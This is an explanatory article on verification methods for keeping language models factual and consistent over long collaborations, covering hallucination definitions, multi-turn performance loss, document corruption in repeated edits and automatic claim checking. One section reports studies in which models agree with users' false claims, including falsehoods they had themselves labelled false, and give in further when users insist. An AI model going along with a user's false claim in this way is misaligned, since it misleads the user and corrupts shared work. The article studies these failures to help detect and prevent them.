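# Verification frameworks for keeping language models factual and consistent in long collaborations

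## What does it mean for a model's output to be grounded and consistent?

Verification frameworks for language models are procedures that check a model's statements against evidence before anyone relies on them, to determine what to keep, change, mark or remove. They matter most in long collaborations, where a person and a model exchange dozens or hundreds of messages over one piece of work, such as a report or a program. False statements enter such work, and statements that somebody has already corrected reappear in later drafts.

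A turn is one message from the user or the model, and the history is the earlier turns that the model receives as input when it writes the next one. A claim is a single statement in the output that a reader can judge true, false or unsupported on its own.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is given all the text so far, adds one, and repeats. The result depends on the numbers fixed inside the model by training and the text it has as input. Anthropic's lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the first parametric memory and the second context.

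A language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, a developer's program resends the full history with every request. The earlier replies in that history may not have come from the model, since a developer can write them by hand. At turn 90, the model's only record of turn 12 is therefore the text of that turn, if it is still in the history. Flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens of context, about three times the length of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application has the model summarize the history and replaces the history with the summary, which may omit details.

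A language model has no built-in mechanism for separating true sentences from false ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces the problem to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text that isn't labeled true or false. Errors in spelling and brackets disappear as models grow because both follow regular patterns, but birthdays don't. If a date rarely appears in the training text, the model has little evidence to learn it from, yet it can still complete the sentence with a date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, they got three well-phrased answers, each with a different wrong date.

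A plausible statement that the available evidence does not support is usually called a hallucination, though usage varies a good deal. The US standards agency, NIST, prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses that term for three kinds of failure that need quite different checks: false content, output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts an earlier statement in the same context.

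### The clinic example

Suppose a user and a model are writing a report on a clinic that costs €600,000 a year. Early on, they record that it has 4,000 patients, which makes the cost €150 per patient. A neighbouring clinic costs €130 per patient, so they conclude in the draft that their clinic is more expensive. Much later, the user finds that the correct count is 5,000 patients, which lowers the cost to €120 per patient and makes the clinic cheaper than its neighbour.

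The count is easy to replace, but the €150 and the conclusion both depend on it, and a search for 4,000 will not find them because neither contains that number. Both also remain in the history alongside the correction, and the model produces its next reply from the whole history.

### Four properties that come apart

A claim can be true, supported by a source, consistent with the conversation, and consistent with the rest of the output. People tend to call all four "accuracy". Suppose the correction has not yet happened, the clinic really has 5,000 patients, the only document on file is an old leaflet that gives 4,500, and the conversation has settled on 4,000. The model now writes a sentence of the form "the clinic has N patients, which makes €100 each".

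| Patient count in the sentence | Is the count true? | Does the leaflet support it? | Does it agree with the conversation? | Does it fit the €100 beside it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | yes | no | no | no (€120) |
| 4,500 | no | yes | no | no (€133) |
| 4,000 | no | no | yes | no (€150) |
| 6,000 | no | no | no | yes |

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source does not support. The added material is often correct because the model has drawn it from elsewhere, so a verifier that deletes everything missing from the source will also delete some true statements.

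Source grounding means that an identified document or data source supports the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a claim *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". The test does not assess whether *P* is correct, and the paper leaves the quality of the source to other measures.

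A model's output can be grounded in a source and still be false. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team put out two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints contained plain warnings, including a statement that the whole paper was made up, so a verifier that read them in full could have rejected the claim. But a peer-reviewed paper later cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, as Osmanovic Thunström recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, and a verifier that checked only that paper would have accepted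 the claim.

Conversational grounding means that a claim rests on things established earlier in the conversation and not since withdrawn. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this interactional grounding and distinguishes it from external grounding, where a claim traces to a cited document. Linguists use "conversational grounding" for the way speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such understanding does not make what follows correct. A claim that rests on earlier agreement can also be wrong, for example if the user and the model agreed on an incorrect figure of 4,000 patients.

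A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong and identified the cases where all 15 repeated the same error. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. Those are open models from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the models of late 2026, but consistency would still not guarantee that an answer is correct.

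Which of the four properties matters depends on the reader's standard. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries may count that reply as an error because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge may not.

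Their definition makes the choice explicit. A function *T*(*x*, *c*) labels each claim *c* in the reply to an input *x* as true, false or unknown. *T* depends on a reference *W*, which may be a document, a database or a simulated world, and on a conflict policy *P*, which determines which information wins when two pieces disagree. The output contains a hallucination if *T* is false for at least one of its claims. In the clinic's case, the natural policy is that a later correction overrides an earlier figure, so "costlier than the neighbour" becomes false once the correction is made. Without a policy, the history supports both 4,000 and 5,000.

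Liu and colleagues classify a claim as unknown, not as a hallucination, if the reference neither confirms nor contradicts it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, counts a claim as a hallucination if its cited source fails to support it. The two definitions can give different hallucination rates for the same text, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

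### The six parts of a verification protocol

A verification step is a separate operation that tests claims and decides what to do with them. The verifier that carries it out can be the same model, another model, a program or a person. An earlier survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), sorted methods by what they correct, where the feedback comes from, its format, when it arrives and how the correction happens. For long collaborations, it helps to expand these five parts to six by separating the verifier from what it checks claims against, because the same verifier can use a document or only its own memory.

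1. The trigger. A check may run at every turn, whenever a new figure appears, when the user corrects something, or once at the end. Frequent checks cost more, and a single late one lets other claims build on the error first.

2. The unit. Most protocols test single claims, though a check can also take a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. A claim has to make sense alone before anyone can test it. Rashkin and colleagues use the reply "he was 25 years old", which becomes testable only as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Hedges belong to the unit as well: "probably costlier" and "costlier" are different claims.

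3. The evidence. This may be a document, the conversation, a computation or the model's own memory. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that the evidence, more than the skill of the verifier, determines how much a pass is worth, and that finer units do nothing to strengthen it.

4. The verifier. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, require it to be separate from whatever produced the text, although a fresh call to the same model with restricted input will do. They distinguish gates, which are fixed program rules that cost almost nothing to run, from judges, which are model calls for questions that no rule can settle. Yin is stricter and refuses to treat a second language model as independent evidence, on the ground that its errors arise in the same way. That seems too strong as a general rule. Tan and colleagues found that of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one wrong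 answer, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1-70B to do the same. A second model is a partial check, then, and better than none.

5. The verdicts. "True" and "false" are too few, because a check can also find no evidence or break down. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a design for checking the work of AI agents, a failed or unavailable check leaves the claim "not verified", and no language model in the system can award a pass directly. Fan and colleagues likewise flag technical failures separately, so that a download error does not look like a false claim.

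6. The consequence. Each verdict needs an action: keep the claim, rewrite it, mark it as doubtful, remove it, or pass it to a person. If the verdict is only advice, the model can ignore it, so Afoud and Wu make it binding. They also cap the number of retries, after which the system abstains.

Abstention means that the model says it does not know, or declines to assert a claim. Counting only correct answers can hide its value. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its 2025 models o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini were right 24% and 22% of the time. However, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and was wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. A user who has to build on the answers would prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini's behaviour, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

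### How the evidence changes the protocol

When the evidence is a document, the protocol begins with retrieval, which means fetching documents or passages and giving them to the model or the verifier. A citation can then fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it. In a content failure, the source exists but does not support the claim attached to it. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Looking up a title is enough to catch a reference failure, but catching this error requires reading the paper, and claim-checking pipelines differ largely in how much they read. A document check also cannot prove that a claim has no support, because a source not yet checked might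 support it.

When the evidence is the conversation, there is less to search, but the record changes as the work goes on. A claim from turn 12 may no longer stand at turn 90 because of a retraction, the withdrawal or correction of something accepted earlier. The verifier has to track which statements still stand and what depends on them, and He and colleagues use a dependency map to do this. When a reply fails the test, their system flags it for a retry, a retraction or human review.

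Checking a calculation gives the most clear-cut result, because a program can repeat it and see whether the answers match. However, this checks only the step from inputs to result. Dividing €600,000 by 4,000 does give €150, so the calculation would pass even if one of those inputs were wrong.

The last option is to check the output against the model's own memory by asking the model the question again, perhaps several times, and comparing the answers. This needs no documents, and disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement proves little for the reasons Tan and colleagues give. The method is close to useless for the clinic, because a model is unlikely to have learned one clinic's patient count in training, and asking again only produces another guess.

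### Where a check could catch the clinic's error

The first chance to catch the error comes when the figure of 4,000 enters the conversation. Checking the figure against the clinic's patient register would have stopped the error before any later step relied on it. If no register is available, the figure can only be marked "not verified", which at least lets later readers know where to look. The division comes next and passes its check. The comparison also passes, since 150 is more than 130.

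The best time to check is probably when the user makes the correction, because the user has just named the premise that failed and a verifier can trace it forward to the €150 and then to the conclusion. Yin's distinction between correctness and completeness matters here, since a verifier may confirm that 5,000 is right and that €120 follows from it, but still miss the sentence in the introduction that nobody put on its list.

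If no such search follows the correction, the error can still be caught in any later reply that repeats "costlier", provided that something compares the reply with the history before the user builds on it. The last chance to catch it is in the finished report, where a verifier can recompute each figure from the 5,000 and find that the summary still gives €150. By then the error may have led to a recommendation to cut the clinic's budget, which this check would miss because the recommendation contains no figure to recompute.

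## Why do errors build up over a long collaboration?

An early error, such as the clinic's wrong patient count, can reach later work because it stays in the chat history. Damage the model does to a document during one edit also remains when the next edit begins. Researchers have measured both effects since 2025.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People seldom put everything they want into their first message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects language models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions across several turns. One was a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The split version has five short messages, or "shards". The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that the fight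 is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12 per hour. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will get three hours, and that wrong answer will be in the conversation history when the last message arrives.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. Whenever the tested model gave a full answer, the system scored it, and the conversation ended once an answer was correct or the shards ran out. This favored the split condition, because a model could make several attempts there but only one when it received the whole instruction at once.

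The researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including code, database queries, maths and summaries. Scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. On database queries, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.3 to 43.8, a relative loss of 55%. Rewording explains little of the loss, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a bullet list in a single message.

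The kind of task matters more. In a side experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they had the whole text from the start. New sentences leave the earlier translation intact, but the fact about melting changes the answer to the whole snowball problem, and a new fact can do the same to the clinic report.

Laban and colleagues also tested whether the models had become less capable or only less reliable. They ran each instruction ten times and calculated two measures from the scores. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, roughly the score of a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points. The models could often still solve the task, but their success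 in any one conversation depended much more on chance. A gap of around 30 points remained even when the randomness of text generation was set to zero, probably because one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

Repeating the user's requirements helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when they were split into shards across turns. The second score rose to 76.6 when the user restated every shard in a final message, and to 65.3 when the user restated all earlier shards at every turn. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

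Their simulated user keeps adding facts and never withdraws any. The experiment therefore measures how well models combine scattered information, but doesn't test how they handle a retraction like the clinic's. The researchers think models would do worse in real conversations, which include misunderstandings and changes of direction.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models lose less accuracy when instructions are split across several messages. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran the same benchmark on five models and scored the last reply of each conversation from 0 to 1. Splitting the instructions lowered the score by 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's loss is about 30% smaller than that of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which is modest progress for two years. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions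 but still lost more than Luna when they were split, so doing well on a single request did not guarantee doing well over several.

Newer models also do not always do better when instructions are split across turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, used only the four tasks that have a right or wrong answer. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 on complete instructions but 48.5 on split ones, lower than the 53.6 of GPT-4o-mini, an older and much smaller model.

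Access to documents does not remove the problem either. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that each require facts from several documents, split each question across several messages, and ran a search before every reply. Across ten models, including Luna, and seven retrieval methods, answer quality fell by 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. Unreliability rose by 47%. They attribute the loss to two faults. Sometimes the casual wording of the messages made a poor search query, so the search missed the right passages. In other cases, the search found the right passages over several turns, but the model failed to combine them.

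Their result matters for verification because a verifier that searches for evidence can suffer from the same poor queries. HippoRAG2, the retrieval method that did best on complete questions, also lost the most points when the questions came in pieces. But restating earlier turns nearly closed the gap for some retrieval methods, a much better result than Laban and colleagues had with models working alone.

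All these conversations are short, and the scores are for whole answers. In HalluHard, the multi-turn benchmark described earlier, individual false claims also became more frequent in later turns.

### Errors that travel through a document

Many long collaborations involve a file that the model edits again and again. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for this repeated editing that covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts and recipes to crystallography and sheet music.

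Grading a long series of edits normally requires someone to write out the correct result of every step. The researchers avoided this by choosing edits that a second instruction can undo. For example, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again in date order. If it does both perfectly, the result matches the original ledger. A program written for each kind of document then compares the content of the two versions. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply.

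Ten such round trips make 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session in which the model receives the current files and one instruction, with no record of the earlier edits. Errors therefore carry forward only through the document, and the chat history cannot explain any decline.

By the end, the three best models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it. Altering it is arguably worse for the user, because a wrong figure in a paragraph that looks complete is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

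Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models handled it with essentially no loss. In the study, a model counts as ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 of the 52 domains. Scores were generally higher for programming formats and highly repetitive documents than for ordinary prose, so a model's success with code is weak evidence that it will handle a report well.

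The researchers gave four GPT models a basic harness, a program that let them read files, write files and run code. Final scores were about 6 points lower on average than without it, and 3 points lower for GPT 5.4. A program can change one line and leave the rest of a file alone, but the models often rewrote the files by hand anyway. The back-and-forth with the tools also gave them two to five times as much text to process.

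Tools may still help. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) says that verification loops and specialized tools can reduce the damage, though it gives no figures for how much. It also describes the benchmark as a stress test and warns against treating the benchmark's simple harness as typical of commercial products. The absolute scores will also become outdated quickly. GPT-4o ended at 14.7, while GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, ended at 71.5, and stronger models have appeared since.

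### How fast do the errors compound?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 after one round trip and 80.9 after ten. The simplest guess is that every round trip preserves the same share *r* of the document, so the score after *n* round trips is 100 × *r*ⁿ. With *r* = 0.968, the score after ten would be 100 × 0.968¹⁰, or about 72. The table shows the same calculation for two other models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Constant compounding predicts after 20 |
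|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |

All three models did better than the formula predicts because their losses slowed down. Gemini lost an average of 2.8% per round trip over the first five and 1.4% over the last five. This is probably partly because some documents are more fragile than others. If half of them lost 6.4% on every round trip and the other half lost nothing, the average loss on the first round trip would be 3.2%, the same as Gemini's, but the average score after ten would be about 76 instead of 72. Repetition may also contribute, because most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so later round trips repeated some of the earlier ones.

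When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions for four GPT models, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and even GPT 5.4 finished below 60.

A short test can give a misleading comparison of two models. After two interactions, which make up one round trip, GPT 5 led Kimi K2.5 by only 0.4 points. After 20 interactions, Kimi led by almost 16 points.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville found that about 80% of the total loss comes from critical failures, which they define as round trips that lose at least 10 points. Most round trips do little harm, and then one ruins a large part of the file, a pattern the averages don't show. After two interactions, 14.9% of GPT 5's runs and 18.5% of Kimi's had included a critical failure. After 20, the figures were 71.5% and 61.3%. Because most of the damage comes in large, sudden losses, a fairly crude comparison of the file before and after each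 edit should detect most of it. A verifier would need to catch small changes everywhere if the damage came in many tiny steps.

Longer documents and irrelevant files made errors worse, and their effects grew with time. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. The standard test also includes related files that the edits don't need, and removing these raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Keeping files small and leaving out irrelevant ones are therefore simple precautions, although neither fixes existing errors.

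### Do the model's own replies mislead it?

DELEGATE-52 shows that errors can build up without any chat history. In a chat, the model's own replies may be another cause. Laban and colleagues observed that models in split conversations often answered too early and filled the gaps with guesses, then relied on those answers in later turns. The models also wrote long replies whose assumptions became hard to tell apart from the user's requests, and they gave too much weight to the first and last turns. These observations don't establish whether the earlier replies caused the later failures.

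To test this, Li and colleagues took finished conversations from the split-instruction benchmark, kept the user's messages, and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final reply again. If its earlier replies had been misleading it, the new answer should be better.

Erasing the models' earlier replies raised the mean score only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 across 2,973 conversations, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by an average of 0.186, so erasing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

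The average change is small because large gains and losses offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores for tool calls rose by 0.223, while scores for code fell by 0.133, perhaps because the earlier replies contained drafts that the final program needed. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. Always deleting the model's earlier replies would therefore do considerable harm.

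Such gains have two other possible explanations, and Li and colleagues ran a control for each. The first is that replacing long replies with one word also shortens the history, which might make it easier to use. On 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the one-word version, so length in words made almost no difference.

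The improvement could still be luck, since a failed conversation may succeed on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. To check this, the researchers also regenerated the final reply from the unedited history for 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The neutral replies beat this plain retry by 0.358. That is far more than 0.027, but the selection favoured conversations that had gone badly, which had much more room to improve.

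To find out which replies hurt the result, they then replaced one reply at a time, kept the user's later messages unchanged, and had the model write all of its later replies afresh. They call this procedure Turn Surgery. They applied it to 237 conversations in which the model had done well with the complete instruction and clearly worse with the split one. In 151 of these (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score. Of all the individual replacements, 31.5% helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse.

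The 63.7% probably overstates how often one bad reply is to blame. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, so it had about six chances to improve by luck. Turn Surgery's average advantage over unedited replays was 0.085 on the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations. The researchers also repeated 60 of the most influential replacements twice, and only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. The effect remains after these checks, but it is smaller and less stable than the 63.7% suggests.

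There is also no way yet to know in advance which reply to remove. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to its influence, so a simple rule such as "drop the oldest replies" would not work. In the clinic's case, the reply containing "costlier than the neighbour" should be removed, but others may contain the agreed outline of the report. A person or program would have to read the replies to tell them apart.

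### Or does it misread what the user means?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues put the blame elsewhere. In their view the models remain perfectly able to do the task, and what fails is their understanding of which task the user wants. They express this by splitting the probability of a reply *R*, given the conversation *C*, into two factors and summing over the possible intentions *I*:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

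P(*R* | *I*) is the model's ability to carry out a clearly stated request, and P(*I* | *C*) is its ability to work out the request from the conversation. People write in fragments and leave things out, so the same words can fit several intentions. The model then assumes the user means what an average user would mean. For example, it may take a new fragment as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. The researchers argue that larger models cannot solve this because they only get better at guessing what the average user wants.

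Their remedy is a mediator, a model that stands between the user and the assistant. It works in three steps:

1. A model called the refiner compares failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests and writes a short list of rules for interpreting the user. Five examples from each task were enough.
2. The mediator reads the conversation so far, applies the rules, and rewrites everything as one complete request.
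3. The assistant answers the rewritten request.

This raised GPT-5.2 from 48.5 to 72.6, GPT-4o-mini from 53.6 to 73.9, and DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode from 60.8 to 81.9. Remembering the facts was evidently not enough, because simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A plain summary of the conversation brought it to 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later, brought it to 56.5.

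The mediator clearly works on this benchmark, but the theory behind it is less convincing. The argument against larger models assumes that the conversation lacks some of the information needed to identify the request. In the split-instruction test, however, the user has supplied all of it by the last turn, and models do well when they receive the same pieces as a list. The models therefore fail to use information they have, a problem that better training could in principle reduce. Luna's smaller loss is consistent with this explanation.

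The mediator's success also doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The assistant receives a rewritten request instead of the conversation, so it no longer sees the user's fragments or its own earlier replies. One of the refiner's rules is that the mediator should take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. If the assistant's wrong guesses were the main problem, that rule alone might account for much of the gain. Giving the assistant both the rewritten request and its old replies would help to decide between the explanations, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

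Although the two explanations differ, they lead to the same practical advice, which is to give the model a current statement of what the user wants, based on what the user said. A mediator that writes this statement can also misread the conversation, and the assistant then receives the error as a clear, confidently worded instruction.

### When the user is the source of the error

Users also make mistakes, and a model that goes along with them adds another false claim to the history. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* with an audit called HAUNT, which uses 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels.

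In the audit, a model first writes two true and two false statements about each work. The same model then labels each statement true or false, or says that it doesn't know. Finally, a user mentions the false statements in conversation as favourite scenes. By then, the model has already produced each of these statements as a falsehood and, in most cases, labelled it false.

For films, DeepSeek's reasoning model agreed with 64.6% of its own falsehoods and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 58.7%. GPT-5 agreed with 13.3%, Grok 4 with 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 with very few. Knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek all scored between 90% and 92% when they only had to label all the film statements. A verifier that passes a test of factual knowledge may still agree with a user's false claim.

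Models made more errors when the user persisted. In a separate test, the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film and insisted that there was one if the model did not confirm it. Averaged over 12 model versions, models confirmed such a scene for 40.9% of films after the first message and 53.3% after the second. The researchers estimate that only 11.6% of the films actually contain a reference. GPT-5 rose from 46.1% to 67.9%, much worse than its 13.3% in the main audit, so a single figure for a model's resistance to pressure is hard to interpret without the wording of the test.

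These were all 2025 models, and newer ones may behave quite differently, though not necessarily better. Within the Gemini and OpenAI families, the oldest version tested held up best. RIT, which led the study, adds in *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* that the ordinary web versions of the chatbots may also behave differently from the versions researchers access through a program. The audit also has no independent answer key, so some of the supposed falsehoods may be true, and the model would have been right to agree with those.

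A model can also be wrong to refuse to agree. Even after the second message, Claude Opus 4 confirmed a Hitler reference in only 9.2% of the films. This is below the estimated true share, so it must have failed to confirm some real references. In a long collaboration, such a failure can do as much harm as giving in. The clinic's user was right about the 5,000 patients, and a model that resisted every challenge would have kept the old figure.

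## How is a claim checked, and how accurate is the check?

Somebody has to check the claim itself to tell the clinic user's correct challenge from a mistaken one. Most automatic checkers do this in six steps. They split a text into claims, make each claim understandable on its own, choose the ones worth checking, look for evidence, judge whether it supports the claim, and then keep, revise or mark the claim.

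The pattern goes back to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. It splits a model-written biography into short facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2024, checks facts against Google search results instead and adds a step that rewrites each fact to make sense on its own. HalluHard's judge and VISTA, a method for checking conversations, follow a similar plan. Researchers also use SAFE's verdicts as the correct answers when testing other methods, as in *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), so those tests treat SAFE's mistakes as correct.

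### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Suppose the corrected clinic report contains this paragraph:

The clinic serves 5,000 patients on €600,000 a year. It spends less per patient than its neighbour, which is impressive for a small team. They will review the contract next year.

The first sentence splits into a claim about patients and a claim about the budget. How finely to split a sentence is a matter of judgment. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but also the claim that California exists. *ElementCheck* (2026) lists splitting too much and changing the meaning among the common faults. Splitting too little is also risky. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*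 (2026), the system sometimes accepted a claim with several parts on evidence for only some of them. A system could likewise accept the whole sentence about the 5,000 patients and the €600,000 when a budget document confirms only the €600,000.

A language model usually splits the text into claims, and it can change the text as it goes. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes models that replace information in a passage with information memorized in training. If a draft called Sydney the capital of Australia, the model might write "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The verifier would pass that claim, and the error would stay in the draft. The paper shows that this can happen but not how often. It may be rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated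 the original and another 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text.

The next step rewrites claims like those 13 to make them complete. For example, "This makes it cheaper" becomes "The clinic costs less per patient than the neighbouring clinic". However, a claim can look complete and still lack necessary context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes AI regulation, and the verifier would then reject the claim even though the original sentence was accurate.

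To measure how much missing context affects the verdict, researchers checked claims twice, once as extracted and once with the missing context added. Across four extractors and two search engines, the verdict differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the two wordings also led to different searches.

The next step is to choose which claims to check, although some systems do this before splitting. "An impressive result" is an opinion, so it is left out. "They will review the contract next year" is harder, since "they" could be the team, the two clinics or somebody else. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, skips any sentence that it cannot interpret with confidence from the question and the nearby text. This avoids checking something the writer never meant, but it leaves the sentence in the report unchecked, so a careful protocol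 would mark it "not verified".

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three claim extractors from 2024 (SAFE's, VeriScore and DnD) on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. All four ran on GPT-4o, which also did most of the grading. The researchers spot-checked its grades by hand.

| Extractor | Extracted claims that the text supports | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
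|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore rarely sends an opinion to the verifier, but it loses 44% of the checkable details before checking starts. SAFE and DnD keep more of these details, but they also send most of the opinions to the verifier.

Cost is another reason to check only some claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid about $7.50 per claim to have three people check model-written answers. At that rate, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $1,500. Checking only the most important claims would save money, but those may be the hardest to check. All six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supporting details. Anthropic's Sonnet 5,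 for example, was 67% accurate on the direct answers and 77% accurate on the details. For three of the six models, though, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

### Finding the evidence and judging it

A verifier can fail because it has the wrong evidence or because it misjudges the right evidence. Niwa and colleagues separated these two causes by giving models the same claims with different amounts of help. The claims came from answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, and the models had to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three verdicts equal weight.

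| What the model received with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Four small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444–0.490 |
| The passage that settles it | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691–0.752 |
| A long extract from the page around that passage | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569–0.670 |
| Extracts from up to ten candidate pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458–0.624 |

Models check claims much more accurately when they have evidence, and they do best when someone has already found the few relevant sentences. The test in the last row is still easier than a real search, because the researchers made sure the extracts included the deciding passage.

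DAVinCI, a framework from Adobe, also treats finding evidence and judging it as two stages. Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe how it works:

1. The system selects evidence for the claim, either a whole passage or a short extract that a question-answering model picks out.
2. A classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
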